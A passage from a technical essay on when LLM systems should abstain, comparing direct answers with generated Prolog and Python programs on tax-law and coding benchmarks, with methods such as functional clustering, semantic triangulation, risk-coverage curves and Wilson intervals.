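GPT-5 was about as good at the questions where its programs failed as at the others, and the same is roughly true of DeepSeek-R1. A failed program from either model was therefore a poor sign that the question was too hard. o3's failures seem to fall on harder questions, but there were only ten, and a model that gets 60% of questions right would get four or fewer out of ten by chance about one time in six.

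The two-program column supports this. GPT-5 would have solved all 53 of the questions it solved once a second time if success depended only on the question, and about 28 of them (53% of 53) if it depended only on chance. It solved 31. For DeepSeek-R1 the corresponding figures are 38, 14 and 17. Whether these two models write a working program is therefore mostly a matter of chance, so a second attempt at a failed program has a good chance of working. Disagreement between two answers about the amount is a much better reason to abstain than a crash.

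### Thresholds on confidence

A two-attempt check has only one setting, but with a confidence score the developer can raise or lower the threshold above which the system answers.

*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025), an earlier paper that Jurayj and colleagues cite, reports that test-time scaling improves selective question answering. Test-time scaling means using more computation on each question, for example on a longer chain of reasoning. The extra computation could help even on questions the model would have got right anyway, if it raises the model's confidence above the threshold for answering.

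The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigned to each token as it wrote. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) ranked the programs from each of four open coding models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by average token probability and kept only those with the highest averages. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, this improved accuracy for only some models. CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 46.0% on all programs to 65.8% on the top tenth, while OpenCoder's fell from 71.2% on all programs to 67.4% on the top quarter.

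On BigCodeBench, whose tasks make heavier use of software libraries, ranking programs by confidence did worse than choosing at random for two models. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder 8.2%, but neither had any working programs among its most confident tenth. CodeLlama's wrong programs had a higher average token probability than its right ones, 0.956 against 0.943. Token probability measures how predictable the text is, so a program that solves the wrong problem can still score highly if its code looks familiar.

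Calibration does not fix this. It converts a score into a probability that matches the observed success rate, so that about 70% of the programs labelled 70% work. Rathnasuriya and Yang applied it and greatly reduced the gap between stated and actual success, but the calibrated scores were hardly better than giving every program the model's overall pass rate. If calibration leaves the programs in the same order, a threshold on the scores cannot separate right programs from wrong ones any better than before.

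### Grouping programs by what they do

Running the programs gives better evidence. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, extend the agreement check from two attempts to a hundred and compare what the programs do instead of how they are written:

1. The model writes many programs for the same task.
2. A model also writes a set of test inputs, without the expected outputs.
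3. A sandbox runs every program on every input and records the outputs.
4. Programs with identical outputs on all the inputs form a group.
5. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it abstains.

Leaving out the expected outputs is sensible because a model that misunderstands the task would also get those wrong. The method works because correct programs produce the same outputs however they are written, whereas random mistakes lead to different outputs.

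They tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems, with 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. On the 212 problems with only one correct output per input, a single program was right about 35% of the time. With the threshold set to allow 2% errors, the system answered 36.8% of the problems. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors and answered 15.6%.

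End-to-end accuracy barely reflects this improvement. It rose from about 35% before the check to about 36% after, although nearly all of the wrong answers had become abstentions.

When comparing models, Ravuri and Amarasinghe define the error rate as the share of all tasks that the system answers wrongly. If the 2% is also a share of all tasks, about 5% of the returned programs were wrong. The result of no errors is based on 33 programs, and they chose the threshold after seeing which answers were wrong. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 33 correct answers out of 33 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

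The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misread. If *C* is the true share of the model's programs that behave like the chosen one, *n* the number sampled and τ the threshold, then for *C* below τ

$$\Pr[\text{accept}]\le e^{-n\,D(\tau\,\|\,C)}$$

where *D* measures how far apart τ and *C* are. The chance of accepting a group that is really too small therefore shrinks very fast as *n* grows. But this limits only the error in measuring how popular a behaviour is. If the model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, a larger sample will establish that more firmly and the system will accept it.

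Test inputs can also miss differences between programs. If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, *m* random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^*m*. If the difference affects 1% of inputs, a hundred random tests miss it 37% of the time. In a tax program, such a difference might be an exception for a rare kind of household.

Group size also doesn't measure how much the other programs disagree. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use a score that does. For each of the other groups, they multiply its share of the sample by the fraction of inputs on which it behaves differently from the program the user would receive. Their main score is the sum of these products. Suppose that program's group contains six of the ten programs sampled. If the other four differ from it on one input in ten, the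 score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If they differ on every input, the score is 0.4. Functional clustering would report 60% confidence in both cases.

On LiveCodeBench, with ten programs and ten inputs per task, the score ranked a random failing program as more doubtful than a random working one 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result held for models as different as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved 31% of the problems on the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 83%. The best token-based measures in Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests reached about 70%, though on other benchmarks and smaller models.

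### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Agreement is evidence only to the extent that mistakes differ. Let *p*₀ be the probability that a model gives the right answer to a question, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on the probabilities of its various wrong answers. If two independent attempts agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{p_0^2}{p_0^2+p_1^2+p_2^2+\cdots}$$

Suppose a model gets Alice's tax right half the time. If its errors are spread evenly over ten amounts, each wrong amount has a probability of 5%, and two matching answers are right 91% of the time. If the error is always $67,040, because the model omits the unemployment tax, matching answers are right only 50% of the time, no more often than a single answer. If the model omits the tax 60% of the time, matching answers are right only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for a single answer. In that case, sampling many answers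 and taking the most common one almost always gives the wrong amount.

On SARA, DeepSeek-V3 gave matching wrong direct answers on 15 questions and GPT-4.1 on 13, although two wrong amounts rarely match to the dollar by accident. In programming, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest group of programs was wrong in 52% of cases. Many of these were problems the model could not solve at all, but even when the sample contained a correct program, a wrong group was larger than every correct group 12% of the time. On one problem, GPT-4o wrote a correct program in 7% of attempts and made the same error in 23%.

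Shared mistakes also raise the threshold needed to avoid errors. Ravuri and Amarasinghe found 14 problems where the models had overlooked a condition in the task, often in the same way. Without those problems, the share that the system could answer with no errors rose from 15.6% to 27.3%. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, only four wrong programs passed the threshold, and all four came from misreading the task. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each task, the models solved all four with high confidence.

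Rewording a question is not usually enough to break up a shared mistake. When Dai and colleagues translated the problems into Chinese and compared the resulting programs with the originals, the check did no better than choosing the largest group. Their own method, semantic triangulation, asks for a different program altogether. If the task is to square a number, the model also writes a program for the reverse task, which takes a square and lists every number that produces it. The checker then verifies that:

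- the original number is in the list,
- every number in the list has the same square, and
- the lists for different squares do not overlap.

An error in the first program goes undetected only if the second program has an exactly matching error, and the two programs usually require different algorithms.

Dai and colleagues sampled 30 programs per problem from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. A program that passed triangulation was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best of the other checks, such as tests or conditions written by the model. When the system had to choose a program or abstain, its selective accuracy was about 7 points higher (95% interval 2.5 to 12.6) than that of a system requiring half the programs to agree. The method used nearly five times as many tokens as choosing the largest group.

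Two thirds of the method's failures were needless abstentions, mostly because the model could not solve the reversed task. Half of the remaining failures came from matching mistakes in the two programs. Often the model had solved the reversed task by reusing its program for the original one, so the second program inherited the error. Dai and colleagues also expect trouble with optimisation tasks and with yes-or-no tasks, where the reverse would be to list every case with the answer "yes". That would rule out much of DeonticBench, where most questions are yes-or-no and the baggage questions require finding the cheapest choice.

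On SARA, the mixed check offers a simpler kind of variety, because the model has to reach the amount in two ways. The best result came from GPT-4.1, using one direct answer and one few-shot program that relied on the hand-written statutes. The system got 47 questions right and none wrong, and abstained on 53. With two direct answers from the same model, it answered 55 questions but got 13 of them wrong.

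With only 47 answers, a true error rate of up to about 6% could still produce no errors. The check also discards many correct answers, since the few-shot programs alone were right on 87 questions and wrong on 8. It was less effective at eliminating GPT-5's errors, leaving 71 right answers, 5 wrong answers and 24 abstentions. GPT-5's few-shot programs had made nine errors, and on five of them the direct answer was wrong by exactly the same amount, again assuming that the check reused the same outputs. A solver can catch arithmetic slips, but the same model interprets the facts for both answers, so both can contain the same misreading.

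### A guarantee and its limits

Choosing a threshold on the test questions, as in the functional clustering experiment, makes it look better than it is. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, choose theirs on separate tasks and attach a statistical guarantee to it. Their system, CodeRefuser, aims to recognise tasks that the model is unlikely to solve in several attempts. If *n* now stands for the number of programs sampled for one task and *c* for the number that are correct, the estimated chance that *k* attempts all fail is

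$$H@k=\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Zhou and colleagues use *k* = 3. The procedure starts with calibration tasks that have reliable tests, so that *H*@3 can be calculated for each. The system groups the programs by behaviour, much as in functional clustering, and tries many thresholds for the minimum group size. For each threshold, it calculates the average risk, counting *H*@3 for each task it accepts and zero for each task it refuses. It then uses a statistical test to keep only the thresholds whose risk is convincingly below a chosen limit. With the paper's settings, the developer can be at least 90% confident that the average risk on new tasks is at most 0.2.

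This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the share of wrong answers. If the model writes 64 programs and half of them are correct, *H*@3 is about 0.12, well below the limit, yet a user who receives one program at random has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one. Because refused tasks contribute zero to the average, the risk can also stay at 0.2 if the system refuses 80% of tasks and fails every time on the rest. The guarantee thus limits failures as a share of all tasks but does not ensure any level of selective accuracy. Zhou and colleagues recognise that a system can lower the risk by refusing most tasks, so they also compare how often different methods have to refuse. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder, their method met the limit by refusing about 30% of the tasks, whereas using a score based on token probabilities required refusing over 80%.

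They also measured the share of refusals that were justified, meaning that the model was likely to fail. On HumanEval, the best version of the system achieved 72% with DeepSeek-Coder, 73% with Qwen2.5-Coder and 92% with CodeLlama. A good part of this came from cleaning up the tests that the model had written. If a task asks for the *n*th Fibonacci number and a test supplies a negative *n*, one correct program may report an error and another may return zero, so they are grouped separately even though both are correct. The system therefore drops inputs on which most programs crash or the outputs vary widely.

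The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold on MBPP, tested it on HumanEval, and concluded that it transferred well. That conclusion is fair for three of the four models, but with Qwen2.5-Coder the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%. A tax assistant calibrated on invented households like SARA's would carry a similar risk when used for real ones.

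### Asking the model to abstain

All these methods put the decision to abstain outside the model. Asking the model to decide takes far fewer resources. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their four coding models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know". They also told the models that a mistake would carry a high penalty and that "I don't know" would carry none.

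In the one case they describe in detail, OpenCoder was asked for a program that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, and it wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares instead. They report that all four models tended to write a program even when they could have declined. However, they give no abstention rates, so the experiment shows that the instruction is unreliable but not how often it fails. These four models are also small and trained to produce code. The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to a stated penalty.

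This kind of instruction works only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. For example, a model that misinterprets "difference" as "sum" has no indication that its program is wrong.

### Repairing failed programs

Abstaining more carefully helps little if most abstentions are crashes on questions the model could have answered. The obvious remedy is to return the error message and let the model try again. In DatalogBench, Li and colleagues gave two coding agents up to four turns per task. After each turn, the test software ran the program on an example and returned either the compiler's error or a sample of the wrong output. The agents solved up to 86.8% of the tasks, compared with at most 75.7% without feedback. Compile failures almost disappeared, and most remaining errors were programs that ran but gave wrong results.

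Some of that improvement came from the example, which let the agents detect when a program ran but was wrong. A taxpayer's question comes without such an example. Retries on SARA would therefore mostly turn crashes into answers of unknown quality, because the solver can report a syntax error such as a missing bracket but not a wrong filing status.

To test how many of those answers would be right, Li and colleagues added the missing declarations to the rejected programs without changing any rules. This repair adds nothing to the model's understanding of the task, but it recovered part of the lost score, so some of the rejected programs had been correct except for the missing declarations.

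Of the programs counted in the second section, 57.0% were correct and the compiler rejected 27.2%. If the rejected programs had been correct as often as those that gave usable output, repairing all of them would have raised the score to about 79%. A lower score would mean either that some programs had further faults or that the rejected programs were worse than the rest. A developer who repairs a parser or a batch of programs can make the same comparison by scoring the recovered answers separately and comparing their accuracy with that of the answers that never needed repair.

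*Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) reports figures of this kind for different tasks. Its system, PIPS, has a model write a Python program for each question, checks the program for common faults, and sends faulty programs back for revision. PIPS checks only the program's form because it has no reference answer to test the program against. The table gives the gain in accuracy on questions where an ordinary program-writing prompt produced a fault that PIPS removed. These questions come from the more algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning problems.

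| Fault | Questions repaired | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 200 | 20.0 |
| Wrong type of output | 297 | 16.8 |
| Unfinished code | 194 | 7.2 |
| Answer written into the program | 1,138 | 5.2 |

A program with a syntax error gives no answer, so its accuracy before the repair was presumably zero. If so, about 40 of the 200 repaired programs were right and 160 were wrong or still unusable. If all 160 gave wrong answers, the repair would raise the total score only when the penalty for an error is less than a quarter of a point. With a higher penalty, the user would be better off with the crashes, so a rise in coverage, or even in end-to-end accuracy, is not enough to justify a repair. These problems are deliberately hard, and a larger share of the repaired programs should be right on easier ones.

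The last row of the table covers programs that only print an answer the model has already worked out. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than half of the programs for algorithmic questions were of this kind. These programs hardly ever crash, so they raise the coverage of program synthesis, but the solver contributes nothing and the output is really a direct answer. Anyone comparing the two routes should check for such programs before crediting the solver.

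Another way to prevent failures is to restrict what the model can write. Dai and colleagues mention methods that enforce a grammar or type system while the model generates code. At each step, the software rules out any token that would make the program invalid, such as a surplus bracket or an ending that leaves a bracket unclosed. This prevents crashes but doesn't stop the model from misreading tax rules. A strict format can also do harm if it doesn't let the model abstain. If the only permitted answer is a dollar amount, a model that would have replied "I don't know" has to invent one, which turns a declared abstention into a wrong answer. The format should therefore include a value that means "no answer".

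When failures are mostly due to chance, running the model again may be enough. GPT-5's programs on SARA were right 53% of the time and wrong 13% of the time. If a second attempt at the 34 failed programs had the same odds, it would add about 18 right answers and 4 wrong ones, raising coverage from 66% to 88% with no loss of selective accuracy. The two-program counts suggest that this estimate is close. Other failures persist through many retries. On MBPP+, Rathnasuriya and Yang gave each of their four models 50 attempts per problem, and each model still left between about 45 and 90 of the 378 problems unsolved. Most of the successes came early, so a developer can set a low limit on retries and lose few solutions.

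### Falling back and choosing a route

The system can also fall back on a direct answer when a program fails. Based on the ranges calculated earlier for SARA, GPT-5 would then get between 76 and 83 answers right out of 100, compared with 76 for direct answers alone and 53 for programs alone. DeepSeek-R1 would get between 71 and 78, compared with 74 for direct answers alone, so the programs might not help. With o3, the total would be between 75 and 79, hardly more than the 75 it gets with programs alone.

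Whether to fall back on a direct answer also depends on the penalty for errors. At least 23 of GPT-5's 34 fallback answers would be right, so they would be worth giving as long as the penalty is below about 2 points. At most 4 of o3's 10 would be right, so they would stop being worth giving by the time the penalty reaches 0.67 points. Given what wrong tax amounts cost, o3 should abstain when its program fails. A system using GPT-5 could request two direct answers and give the amount only if they match, which would keep many of the recovered answers and remove some of the wrong ones.

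A fallback starts only after one route has failed, so a program that runs but prints a wrong amount never triggers it. PIPS is designed to pick the better route in advance. Before answering, the model rates the question on ten points, such as how easy it would be to formalise and how likely a program is to run correctly. A simple statistical model uses these ratings to choose between a program and written reasoning. Stein and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

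The choice of route affected the result on 24.8% of the questions, where one route was right and the other wrong. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, PIPS chose correctly in 65.3% of these cases. Choosing at random would be correct in half of them, so PIPS gained just under 4 points of overall accuracy over random choice. A perfect choice would have added nearly 9 more. The model's ratings of its own abilities contain some information about which route will work, but they are only a rough guide.

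There is similar room for improvement on SARA. Under the same assumption as before, at least one of the two routes gave the right answer on 83 questions for GPT-5, 79 for o3, 78 for DeepSeek-R1 and 60 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's total is 12 more than its better route achieved alone. These totals are the most a system could get right by choosing between the two outputs. When both routes fail, the best it can do is abstain.

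## Comparing systems that answer different questions

Abstaining on hard questions raises a system's selective accuracy simply because the remaining questions are easier. Suppose a tax law test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and two systems would each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. The first answers everything and gets 54 + 12 = 66 right, a selective accuracy of 66%. The second skips the hard questions and gets 54 out of 60 right, or 90%. The second is better at choosing what to answer, which is useful, but both would score 66% if they answered every question.

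Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data. They imagine a company that offers a free image recognition system that sometimes abstains and a paid version that always answers. A customer who has tested only the free version wants to know how accurate the paid one would be. Choe and colleagues call that accuracy the counterfactual score. It generally differs from selective accuracy unless the abstentions are a random subset of the inputs. If the system always abstains on the same inputs, testing cannot reveal the score, because the answers it withholds could be arbitrarily bad. Evaluators can estimate the score if every input has some chance of getting an answer and the test data were not used in training.

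GPT-5's programs on SARA seem to meet the condition about chance for many questions, since whether they ran was largely a matter of luck. But the proof also assumes that the input determines the hidden answer. This assumption fails when a model writes a new program at each attempt, because the answer can vary between programs, and a badly garbled program may be more likely both to crash and to misstate a rule. Repeated attempts can therefore show how accurate the running programs would be across all the questions, but not what the crashed programs would have answered.

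### Bounds from published totals

Published totals sometimes settle a comparison even without the individual answers. Suppose one system answers all *n* questions and gets *c* right, while another answers only *m* of them. At most *n* − *m* of the first system's correct answers can fall on questions that the second left out. The number *k* that it got right on the *m* shared questions therefore satisfies

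$$\max(0,\;c-(n-m))\;\le\;k\;\le\;\min(c,\;m)$$

GPT-5 got 76 of SARA's 100 amounts right when answering directly, and its programs answered 66. If all 34 failed programs fell on questions it had answered correctly, 42 of its direct answers on the other 66 were right, or 63.6%. If the 34 included all 24 of its wrong direct answers, all 66 were right. The same calculation for the four strongest models in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment gives these ranges:

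| Model | Questions answered by programs | Programs right | Direct answers right on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90 | 83.3% | 51.1–62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 80.3% | 63.6–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 79.2% | 45.8–100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 55.7% | 25.7–68.6% |

The totals are not enough to rank the two routes for GPT-5, because 80.3% lies inside the range. Of the nine models in the experiment, they are enough only for o3, whose direct answers were right at most 62.2% of the time on the questions its programs answered.

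o3's result is unlikely to be due to chance. In the arrangement least favourable to programs, the program alone was right on 34 of the 90 questions and the direct answer alone was right on 15. If the two routes were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

If the agreement checks reused the outputs from the single-attempt tests, GPT-5's range narrows to the 70–80% estimated earlier, so its direct answers could at best have matched its programs. DeepSeek-R1's range also narrows, but it still includes the programs' result.

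The bounds are also tighter when there are fewer abstentions. With the hand-written statutes and worked examples, GPT-5's programs answered 95 questions and got 90.5% right, while its direct answers were right on between 74.7% and 80.0% of the same questions. For seven of the nine models, the programs' accuracy was above the upper bound for direct answers. For R1-70b, direct answers were right at least as often as the programs. The comparison is undecided only for DeepSeek-R1, which had 44 abstentions. As before, though, the models were given worked examples only when writing programs.

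*AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect models' judgments, applies worst-case bounds to replies that its parser could not read as yes or no. These made up 5,965 of 84,088 replies, and more than two thirds came from two models that often gave conditional answers such as "This depends on". Even in the worst case, the main effect kept the same direction, but its size was less certain. *AMEL* considers both extremes implausible because they require every missing reply to push the result the same way. The ends of GPT-5's range are implausible for the same reason, but bounds are useful when nobody knows where the missing answers would fall.

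### The same questions

Researchers who have the individual outputs can compare the systems on the questions that both answered. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does this for models that sort documents into 16 categories. Its main results count unreadable replies as errors. On 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b produced 9 such replies and Mistral 7B produced 2,771. The study repeated its comparisons of three prompts after excluding every document for which any of the prompts had produced an unreadable reply. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points under each prompt, and none of the comparisons changed direction.

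Removing each system's missing answers means that the systems are scored on different questions. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese form of fortune-telling. Kimi-K3 ranked first and Qwen3.8-Max third when invalid responses counted as wrong, but Qwen3.8-Max ranked first when only valid responses were scored. The study does not present the second ranking as a replacement leaderboard, because that ranking depends on which requests happened to go through.

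The subset of questions that every system answered can also be too small or too easy to be informative. R1-32b and R1-70b each answered only three SARA questions with programs, so a comparison of all nine models on their shared subset would include at most three questions. If one system abstains on every question that is difficult for it, those questions are also excluded from the other system's score, even if the other system answers them correctly.

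Similar selection can occur without abstentions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tests whether models abstain when none of the options in a multiple-choice question is correct. Two of its measures use only questions that the model answered correctly in all three runs of the original version. On one set of mathematics questions, that left 1,068 for GPT-5-mini and 726 for GPT-4.1-nano. This selection suits a test of whether a model will choose a wrong option on a question it can otherwise answer, but a difference between the two models' scores could partly reflect the different questions.

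### The same share of questions

Matched coverage in its second sense lets each system choose its own questions but requires both to answer the same share. This suits a user who wants a system to handle, say, two thirds of all cases and doesn't mind which ones. The comparison measures both how well a system answers and how well it chooses which questions to answer.

One system needs an adjustable threshold so that it can be set to answer the same share of questions as the other. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, with a filter applied to the same model without that training. The filter samples ten more answers to each question and withholds the original answer if the meanings of those ten vary too much. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, TruthRL's version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of the questions, so they set the filter to release the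 same share. TruthRL got 16.2% of its answers wrong, and the filtered model got 22.1% wrong.

To explain the gap, they split the risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong. If *C* is the coverage and *r*₀ the original model's error rate without abstaining, then

$$r=\frac{r_0}{C}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-C}{C}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

*G*<sub>ans</sub> is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*<sub>dis</sub> is the share of abstentions on questions the original model would have got wrong. The first term is the same for both systems because they started from the same model and have the same coverage. On TriviaQA, TruthRL had a 6.1-point advantage from better answers and a 0.2-point disadvantage from slightly worse choices about what to withhold, which accounts for the 5.9-point gap.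 Training the original model for accuracy alone and then adding the filter reduced its risk to 17.7%.

On SARA, GPT-5 had higher coverage and selective accuracy when it answered directly, with answers accepted only if two matched, than when it wrote programs. Randomly dropping some of the accepted answers would lower coverage to the programs' 66% without changing the expected selective accuracy, so direct answering with this check would also be more accurate at equal coverage.

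### Risk-coverage curves

Changing a system's confidence threshold changes its coverage and can change its risk. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage. The first point is the risk for the most confident answer, the second is the risk for the two most confident answers, and so on. The table shows these risks for two systems that each answer five questions and get three right.

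| Answers released | System A's next answer | Risk for A | System B's next answer | Risk for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | Wrong | 100% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | Right | 50% |
| 3 | Wrong | 33.3% | Right | 33.3% |
| 4 | Right | 25% | Right | 25% |
| 5 | Wrong | 40% | Wrong | 40% |

At full coverage the systems are equally good. If each releases only two answers, A makes no mistakes and half of B's answers are wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses this into one number by averaging the risks:

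$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,\qquad R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{(i)}$$

In this formula, *N* is the number of answers, and *e*<sub>(i)</sub> is 1 if the *i*th most confident answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A lower AURC is better, and A's is 0.197 while B's is 0.497. Even a perfect ranking, which puts both errors last, would score 0.13, because AURC includes every answer the system gives, even the wrong ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports the excess over a perfect ranking's score, which would be 0.067 for A and 0.367 for B.

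AURC weights confident errors heavily. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) derives that an error at rank *r* adds (1/*r* + … + 1/*N*)/*N* to the total, because it raises the risk at that rank and every later one. With five answers, an error at the top rank counts 11 times as much as one at the bottom. With 100 answers, as on SARA, it counts 519 times as much, so a single confident mistake can decide which system has the lower AURC.

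*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the errors by the total number of questions instead of the number answered. In the example, this reduces the areas to 0.16 for A and 0.24 for B. With 100 answers, an error at the top rank adds 100 times as much to the area as an error at the bottom rank. This measure suits someone who cares how many wrong answers a whole batch of questions will produce. AURC is more relevant to someone who will act only on the few most confident answers.

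When two systems' curves cross, either area can hide that the better system depends on coverage. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests on MBPP+, OpenCoder beat Qwen2.5-Coder by 71.2% to 65.9% on all problems, but Qwen2.5-Coder led by 80.0% to 67.4% when each model released only the quarter of its answers with the highest confidence. A developer who needs every problem attempted should choose OpenCoder, and one who can accept 25% coverage should choose Qwen2.5-Coder. The average risk over all levels of coverage would not help either developer choose.

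### Outputs without a confidence score

Failed outputs don't fit naturally into a confidence ranking, because a confidence score describes how likely an answer is to be right and a crashed program gives no answer. Scoring every crash as zero would treat crashes as the model's lowest-confidence answers, although GPT-5's crashes were not concentrated on the questions that were hardest for it.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating all their metrics only on questions for which every method they compare gave a valid output. Replies that are in the wrong format or repeat themselves endlessly are invalid, but a clear "I don't know" is valid. They considered counting invalid outputs as errors, but most came from models that had not yet had the accuracy training, so this would have made their own method, which adds that training, look better than it is.

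Excluding failed outputs is reasonable in a study of how well models decide to abstain, although the results then cover only questions on which the output did not fail. It would be a poor choice for comparing direct answers with programs, because it would hide the main drawback of writing programs. On SARA, it would remove 34 questions for GPT-5 and 97 for R1-70b. Any study that excludes failed outputs should report how many there were for each system.

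Alternatively, the failed outputs can stay in the denominator, and the curve can stop early. Zhang and colleagues did this for declared abstentions when they added a confidence filter to TruthRL. The filter could withhold more answers but couldn't supply any where the model had abstained, so the curve ended at TruthRL's own coverage. A curve for GPT-5's programs would likewise end at 66% coverage. Because risk usually rises with coverage, comparing the area under this curve with the area under one that continues to 100% would put the system with the longer curve at a disadvantage. Both areas should be calculated over the same range, from zero to 66%.

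### What 28 to 80 questions can show

Comparisons on the same questions are still uncertain when there are few of them. Dou and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in DeonticBench's scores with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Draw as many cases as the hard subset contains, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
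2. For each drawn case, pick one of the model's three or four outputs at random.
3. Calculate the accuracy or macro-F1.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Picking one output per case makes the interval describe a single run of the model, including the random variation in that run. An interval for the average of all the outputs would be narrower.

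On the 28 immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 scored 71.5 with direct answers (interval 55.1 to 88.1) and 65.9 with programs written without examples (interval 47.6 to 83.7). This difference is no basis for preferring either method. The intervals for direct answers and programs overlap for seven of the eight general-purpose models on these appeals. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose direct answers were probably mostly unreadable. Larger differences are still clear, as on the 80 baggage questions, where o3's interval was 83.8% to 96.3% with worked programs and 26.3% to 48.7% with direct answers.

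The number of questions seems enough to explain the wide intervals, although Dou and colleagues suggest that they reflect variability beyond the effects of sample size. For a score of 41.5% on 80 questions, the standard formula for a proportion gives a margin of 10.8 points, which is close to the bootstrap margins of 11.0 and 11.5 for GPT-4.1's score of 41.5%.

The bootstrap can also be too optimistic on small tests. Kimi K2 got no baggage fee right with programs written without examples, and its interval runs from 0.0 to 0.0, because redrawing nothing but failures can only produce more failures. The Wilson interval handles this better. If a share *p̂* of *n* answers is right, its 95% limits are

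$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If a system answers none of 80 questions correctly, the upper confidence limit on its accuracy is 4.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals and those based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy less often than they should, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

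One system may be better than another even if their intervals overlap. Both systems answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. Suppose one system gets 48 of 80 questions right and another gets 36, a difference of 15 points. Treating the results as independent gives an interval of roughly 0 to 30 points. But if both systems got the same 34 questions right, their results differ on only 16 questions, and the first system got 14 of those right. The paired interval, calculated with the Bonett-Price method, then runs from about 5 to 24 points and excludes zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this method for yes-or-no outcomes on fewer than 100 questions. In the paper's simulations, no bootstrap method for such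 paired data reached the intended 95%, even with 100 questions.

### A reporting table

A report on a system that can abstain should include the parser as well as the scores, so that readers can make these comparisons themselves. The parser matters because the same extraction rule can work on one test and fail on another. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, pattern matching failed on 0.1% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's replies to a school science test and 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

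This table uses Jurayj and colleagues' counts for o3 and GPT-5 on SARA's 100 amount questions, without the hand-written statutes. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| | o3, direct | o3, programs | GPT-5, direct | GPT-5, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 | 75 | 76 | 53 |
| Incorrect | 44 | 15 | 24 | 13 |
| Abstained | 0 | 10 | 0 | 34 |
| Failed outputs by cause | None | Crashes, wrong format and timeouts combined: 10 | None | Crashes, wrong format and timeouts combined: 34 |
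| Coverage | 100% (96–100) | 90% (83–94) | 100% (96–100) | 66% (56–75) |
| Selective accuracy | 56% (46–65) | 83.3% (74–90) | 76% (67–83) | 80.3% (69–88) |
| Points, penalty 0 | 56 | 75 | 76 | 53 |
| Points, penalty 1 | 12 | 60 | 52 | 40 |
| Points, penalty 3 | −76 | 30 | 4 | 14 |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source of the answer | Amount in the reply | SWI-Prolog output in the required format | Amount in the reply | SWI-Prolog output in the required format |
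| Counted as correct | Match to the nearest dollar | Match to the nearest dollar | Match to the nearest dollar | Match to the nearest dollar |
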